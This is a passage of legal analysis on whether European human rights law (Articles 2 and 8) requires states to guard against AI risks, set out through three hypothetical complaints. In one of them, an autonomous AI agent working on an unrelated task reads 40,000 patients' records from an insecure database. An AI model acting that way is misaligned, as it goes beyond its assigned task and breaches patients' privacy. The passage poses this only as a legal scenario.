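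The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an aircraft that lands in Brussels is physically in Belgium, whereas a model may run on servers in another country. The ruling also shows only that legislators may impose such conditions, not that human rights require them to. But the ruling would make it harder for a European government to claim that it has no power over a foreign system used within its borders.

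Conditions of this kind do not affect an attacker who never seeks market access. Against an attacker, the state's duty would mostly be to defend the services people depend on.

### National courts first

The applicants in Duarte Agostinho had not brought any case in Portugal. They argued that the broad right to a healthy environment in the Portuguese constitution was too uncertain to be an effective remedy. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because Portuguese courts can apply and enforce that right directly. The applicants could also have asked the administrative courts to order the authorities to act, claimed damages from the state, or brought an *actio popularis*, which Portuguese law allows although the Convention does not. No Portuguese court had yet decided a climate case, but the judges said that mere doubt about a remedy's chances does not excuse an applicant from trying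 it.

The government must first show that a remedy was effective and available in practice. If it does, the applicant must show that she used it or had a good reason not to. A government with no law on AI may find its burden harder to meet than Portugal did, since Portugal could point to a series of environmental laws.

However, an applicant should not rely on a gap in national law to bypass the national courts. The Court said that it is not a court of first instance and lacks the capacity to establish basic facts in large numbers of cases. Without findings from a national court, she would have to prove a disputed technical danger for the first time in Strasbourg.

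In the Swiss climate case, according to the European Court of Human Rights, the women and their association asked the Swiss government, a ministry and two federal offices for a formal decision on those bodies' failures to act. They listed the steps they wanted, including starting work on new legislation. Someone worried about AI could begin with a similar request. She should rely on Articles 2 and 8 from the start, because the national courts must first have a chance to consider the substance of her Convention complaint.

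### A state that sets no binding limits

Suppose a company trains some of the world's most capable AI models in a European country outside the EU. Ministers have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the company follows only its own safety policy. No law requires it to keep the risk below a set level, or to stop if it cannot. A resident and an association with 3,000 members ask the government for binding limits, lose in every national court, and apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

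The applicants should be able to meet the requirements on jurisdiction and domestic remedies. The resident would probably fail on victim status, because she is no more exposed to the danger than anyone else in the country. The judges might apply the general rule on future harm or borrow the stricter climate test. She could also argue that fear of a catastrophe is already damaging her mental health. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions made a similar argument about climate anxiety in Duarte Agostinho, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected the case on jurisdiction and domestic remedies, so the argument remains untested.

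The association would probably fail too, because the Court in Cannavacciuolo limited the exception for associations to climate change. The judges would then not have to choose between Article 2 and Article 8, and relying on Article 8 would not help either applicant.

That would be frustrating for the applicants, because their case on the state's duty is stronger. A government that acknowledges a grave danger and has no binding rules for it is hard to defend under Article 8, which requires rules suited to the activity and its level of risk. If the judges reached that question, they might well find a breach, though they would still leave the government to choose the limits. The applicants would be much less likely to succeed under Article 2, because experts disagree about whether the most extreme danger is real, let alone imminent.

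Predicting that both applicants would fail on standing could be too pessimistic. The danger comes from one company, which the respondent state can regulate directly. The resident could therefore compare herself to someone living near a dangerous plant and ask the Court to use the ordinary test it applied in Campania. She could also cite Judge Krenc's point that a strict test for individuals leaves a gap unless associations can complain.

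These are good arguments, and a Chamber might accept them. But the AI applicants would be asking the Court to take a more generous approach than it took in the Campania case, and with weaker evidence. The Campania residents could show that waste had polluted the places where they lived, and the Court still rejected their associations' complaints.

### A 5% chance of catastrophe over 24 years

The resident might try to prove her exposure with a number. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 24 years, the chance is the same every year, and the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country. These are assumptions for the sake of the example, not estimates. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all 24 years is then 95%, so the yearly chance *p* is:

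(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.95, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/24) ≈ 0.0021

This is about 0.21% a year, or 1 in 470, for every resident. In a country of ten million people, it is equivalent to an average of about 21,000 deaths a year. The resident could fairly say that no government would tolerate a factory that killed that many people.

Although the figure is large, it is the same for every resident, so it does not show why she in particular should be able to complain about a danger to the whole country. If the Court applied the climate test, a 50% chance would not be enough by itself, because she would still have to show a pressing need for individual protection. The Grand Chamber's remark about life expectancy does not remove this requirement, since it helps only people who already have victim status.

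The 5% figure also doesn't show when the danger will arise. The risk might begin tomorrow and stay constant, or there might be almost none until the last few years. The yearly figure of 0.21% depends on the example's assumption that the risk is constant. Judges deciding whether a threat is imminent would want evidence for that assumption and an explanation of where the 5% came from.

Even if the resident could prove the figure, she could not show that 0.21% a year is enough, because the Court has set no numerical threshold for either article. National judges have occasionally considered percentages, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012). Melanie Rabone was a voluntary psychiatric patient who had attempted suicide. On 19 April 2005 the hospital allowed her home for two days, and she took her own life the next day. Her parents argued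 that the hospital had breached her right to life.

One expert put the patient's risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left hospital, 10% the next day and 20% the day after, according to Szmukler, Richardson and Owen (2013) in *'Rabone' and four unresolved problems in mental health law*. The other expert put it at 70%. The trial judge found that the risk was "real but not immediate", according to Mental Health Law Online's entry on *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2009). The UK Supreme Court held that the risk was real, because any competent psychiatrist would have thought she needed protection, and immediate, because it existed when she left and continued throughout her leave.

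The two courts therefore differed over how near the danger was, not over whether the percentage was high enough. Both examples use a figure of 5%, but Melanie Rabone faced that risk on a single day. A yearly risk of 0.21% is about 1 in 170,000 a day, thousands of times lower. Rabone was also a particular patient in the hospital's care, and the experts agreed that she needed protection, whereas AI experts do not agree in the same way about catastrophic risk.

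The resident could still get some help from the case. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2012) summarised the judgment as requiring a risk that is "more than remote or fanciful", and a 5% chance of catastrophe would hardly be fanciful. Szmukler and colleagues also doubt that either expert's estimate was realistic. They calculate that about 1 in 285 patients admitted to English hospitals mainly to prevent suicide took their own lives during the admission. If Melanie Rabone's true risk was close to that, the judges accepted a risk not much greater than 1 in 470 as "real and immediate", though over a much shorter period. But they did not know that they were doing so, and the British decision does not bind the Court in Strasbourg.

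### A hospital that ignored warnings

Now suppose a woman needs dialysis three times a week at a public hospital. The national cybersecurity agency has written to the health ministry twice to warn that the dialysis machines depend on a network with a known weakness, and that an AI agent broke into it within a few hours in the agency's tests. The ministry has done nothing, and nobody has attacked the hospital yet.

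The patient lives in the state she is complaining about, and a future attacker's location does not matter because her complaint is about the ministry's failure to act. The state is also responsible for the hospital, because the European Court of Human Rights treated a public hospital's acts as the state's own in *I v. Finland* (2008). Before applying to Strasbourg, she must ask a national court to order the repair of the network. If the judge agrees, or if the ministry repairs the network to avoid losing, she gets what she needs without that application.

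If she does have to go there, she should qualify as a victim under the ordinary test, because the danger threatens a limited group of people and the hospital has their names. Article 8 probably applies as well because, as in the Milford Haven case, an official body has recognised a danger that could reach the applicant. The government might cite Tănase, in which a road accident fell outside Article 8 partly because the victim had chosen to drive, but the patient cannot sensibly choose to go without dialysis.

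Article 2 is more difficult. The agency's tests are good evidence that the risk is real, and an attack could happen on any day she is connected to a machine. But the Court did not apply Article 2 to the Vladivostok residents who were out when the flood came, and she has not yet been caught in an attack.

The government could also argue that this is a medical case. Szmukler and colleagues explain that in Rabone the British judges extended the duty to act on a real and immediate risk to cover voluntary psychiatric patients. The judges distinguished these patients from ordinary medical and surgical patients, partly because a surgical patient accepts the risk of an operation by consenting to it. Bevan Brittan adds that ordinary medical negligence does not on its own make a state responsible under Article 2.

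Neither point fits the dialysis patient well. She agreed to the medical risks of dialysis, but nobody told her about the network, so she cannot have accepted that risk. The ministry also ignored two written warnings, which is quite different from a doctor making a mistake during treatment. She could therefore make a respectable claim under Article 2. But the Court would probably examine the complaint under Article 8 without deciding whether Article 2 applied, as it usually does when a danger comes from one source.

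She would then have a good chance of winning. The government could argue that hospitals have limited money and many weaknesses to repair, and judges usually take that argument seriously. But it would have to show that the ministry had weighed the cost of the repair against the danger, and the ministry never replied to the agency. If she won, the state would have to secure the network, though the judges would probably not tell it how.

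The government's best answer is that the patient has shown only that someone could break into the network, not that she would be harmed. Nurses might be able to run the machines without the network, or the hospital might be able to move her elsewhere in time. If so, an attack would be a major nuisance but not a threat to her life, and it might not be serious enough for Article 8. An AI agent that can enter a network may still be unable to interfere with the equipment connected to it. The patient would need evidence about her own hospital, such as a report on what happened to patients when its network failed before.

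### Health records on an insecure system

The third complaint is about a past event. While working on another task, an autonomous AI agent found a public health database with weak access controls and read 40,000 patients' records. Several of those patients complain that the state failed to protect their data.

Their main authority is I v. Finland. The applicant was a nurse in the eye clinic of a public hospital and received treatment for HIV at another clinic in the same hospital. Early in 1992, when staff could freely look at the patient register, she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. After she told her doctor, the hospital limited access to each patient's records to the clinic treating that patient, and registered her under a false name. It did not renew her contract in 1995.

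She asked a regional authority to find out who had looked at her file. The hospital could not say, because its system showed only the five most recent consultations, and only by department, not by person. The system deleted even this information when the file went back to the archive. When she claimed damages, the Finnish courts found no firm evidence that anyone had read her records unlawfully, although the appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks. She lost and had to pay the hospital's legal costs.

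The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 8. It said the Finnish courts had overlooked the hospital's poor record-keeping when they required the applicant to prove that someone had read her file. If the hospital had restricted access properly or kept a full log, she would have been in a better position to prove her case. The decisive fact was that the hospital's system did not comply with Finland's own data law. The state had to provide "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access", and a right to claim compensation after a leak was not enough.

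The 40,000 patients have a stronger case on the facts, because they know that an outsider read their records. Each should easily qualify as a victim, however many patients there are, because she complains about her own file. Health records clearly fall within private life, so Article 8 applies. The patients must first use the remedies in national data law, as the Finnish nurse did.

A government might object that no human being read the records. I v. Finland suggests that this objection would fail, because the nurse won without proving that anyone had opened her file. The breach was the failure to secure the records, and the AI agent's access to them is evidence of that failure. But the objection could reduce the compensation. The nurse received 8,000 euros for what she had suffered, 5,771.80 euros for the hospital's costs, which she had been ordered to pay, and 20,000 euros for her own costs.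 The Court refused her claims for lost income and the loss on the sale of her home because it saw no sufficient link between them and the breach. Patients whose records only a machine has read may get less than 8,000 euros, or nothing beyond a finding in their favour.

Article 2 does not help these patients, because reading a record does not endanger anyone's life. It could be relevant if the agent had changed the records, for example by deleting an allergy or altering a dose.

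So the patients would probably win under Article 8. The main reason for doubt is that the Finnish hospital had broken national law and faced the simple problem of colleagues looking at files they had no reason to open. If a state had followed good security practice and an AI agent had still got in through an unknown weakness, the state would argue that no system can exclude every possibility of access. The Court might well agree, since it does not normally expect the impossible. The patients' case therefore depends on showing that the authorities knew or should have known about the weak controls.

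A win would oblige the state to protect its health records, but not to limit what AI developers may build. The judgment could still help the dialysis patient if the insecure network also holds her medical records. She could add a complaint about her data without having to prove that an attack was likely or that it would interrupt her treatment.

### The complaints compared

The table gives the predicted result for each complaint at each stage. In the first results column, the entries below victim status apply only if the Court allows the resident or the association past that stage.

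| Stage | No binding limits on an AI developer | Insecure hospital network | Insecure health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | No obstacle for people in the host state; people abroad would fail | No obstacle, wherever the attacker is | No obstacle, wherever the developer is |
| Domestic remedies | Slow, but no obstacle once the applicants have lost in the national courts | The patient must first seek an order to repair the network, which may solve the problem | The patients must first use national data law |
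| Victim status | The resident and the association both probably fail | The patient probably qualifies | Each patient qualifies |
| Article 2 | Unlikely to apply | Arguable, but the Court may not decide | Does not apply |
| Article 8 | Could apply | Probably applies | Applies |
| Duty | A breach is likely if there are no binding rules | A breach is likely if the ministry ignored clear warnings | A breach is likely if the authorities should have known of the weakness |
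| Remedy | A declaration; the state chooses the limits | A declaration; the state must secure the network | A declaration and perhaps modest compensation; the state must secure the records |
| Most likely point of failure | Victim status and association standing | Proof that an attack would seriously harm the patient | Proof that the state's security was inadequate |
| Does Article 8 change the result? | Probably not | Probably yes, because the patient need not prove a real and imminent risk to life | Yes, because there is no claim under Article 2 |
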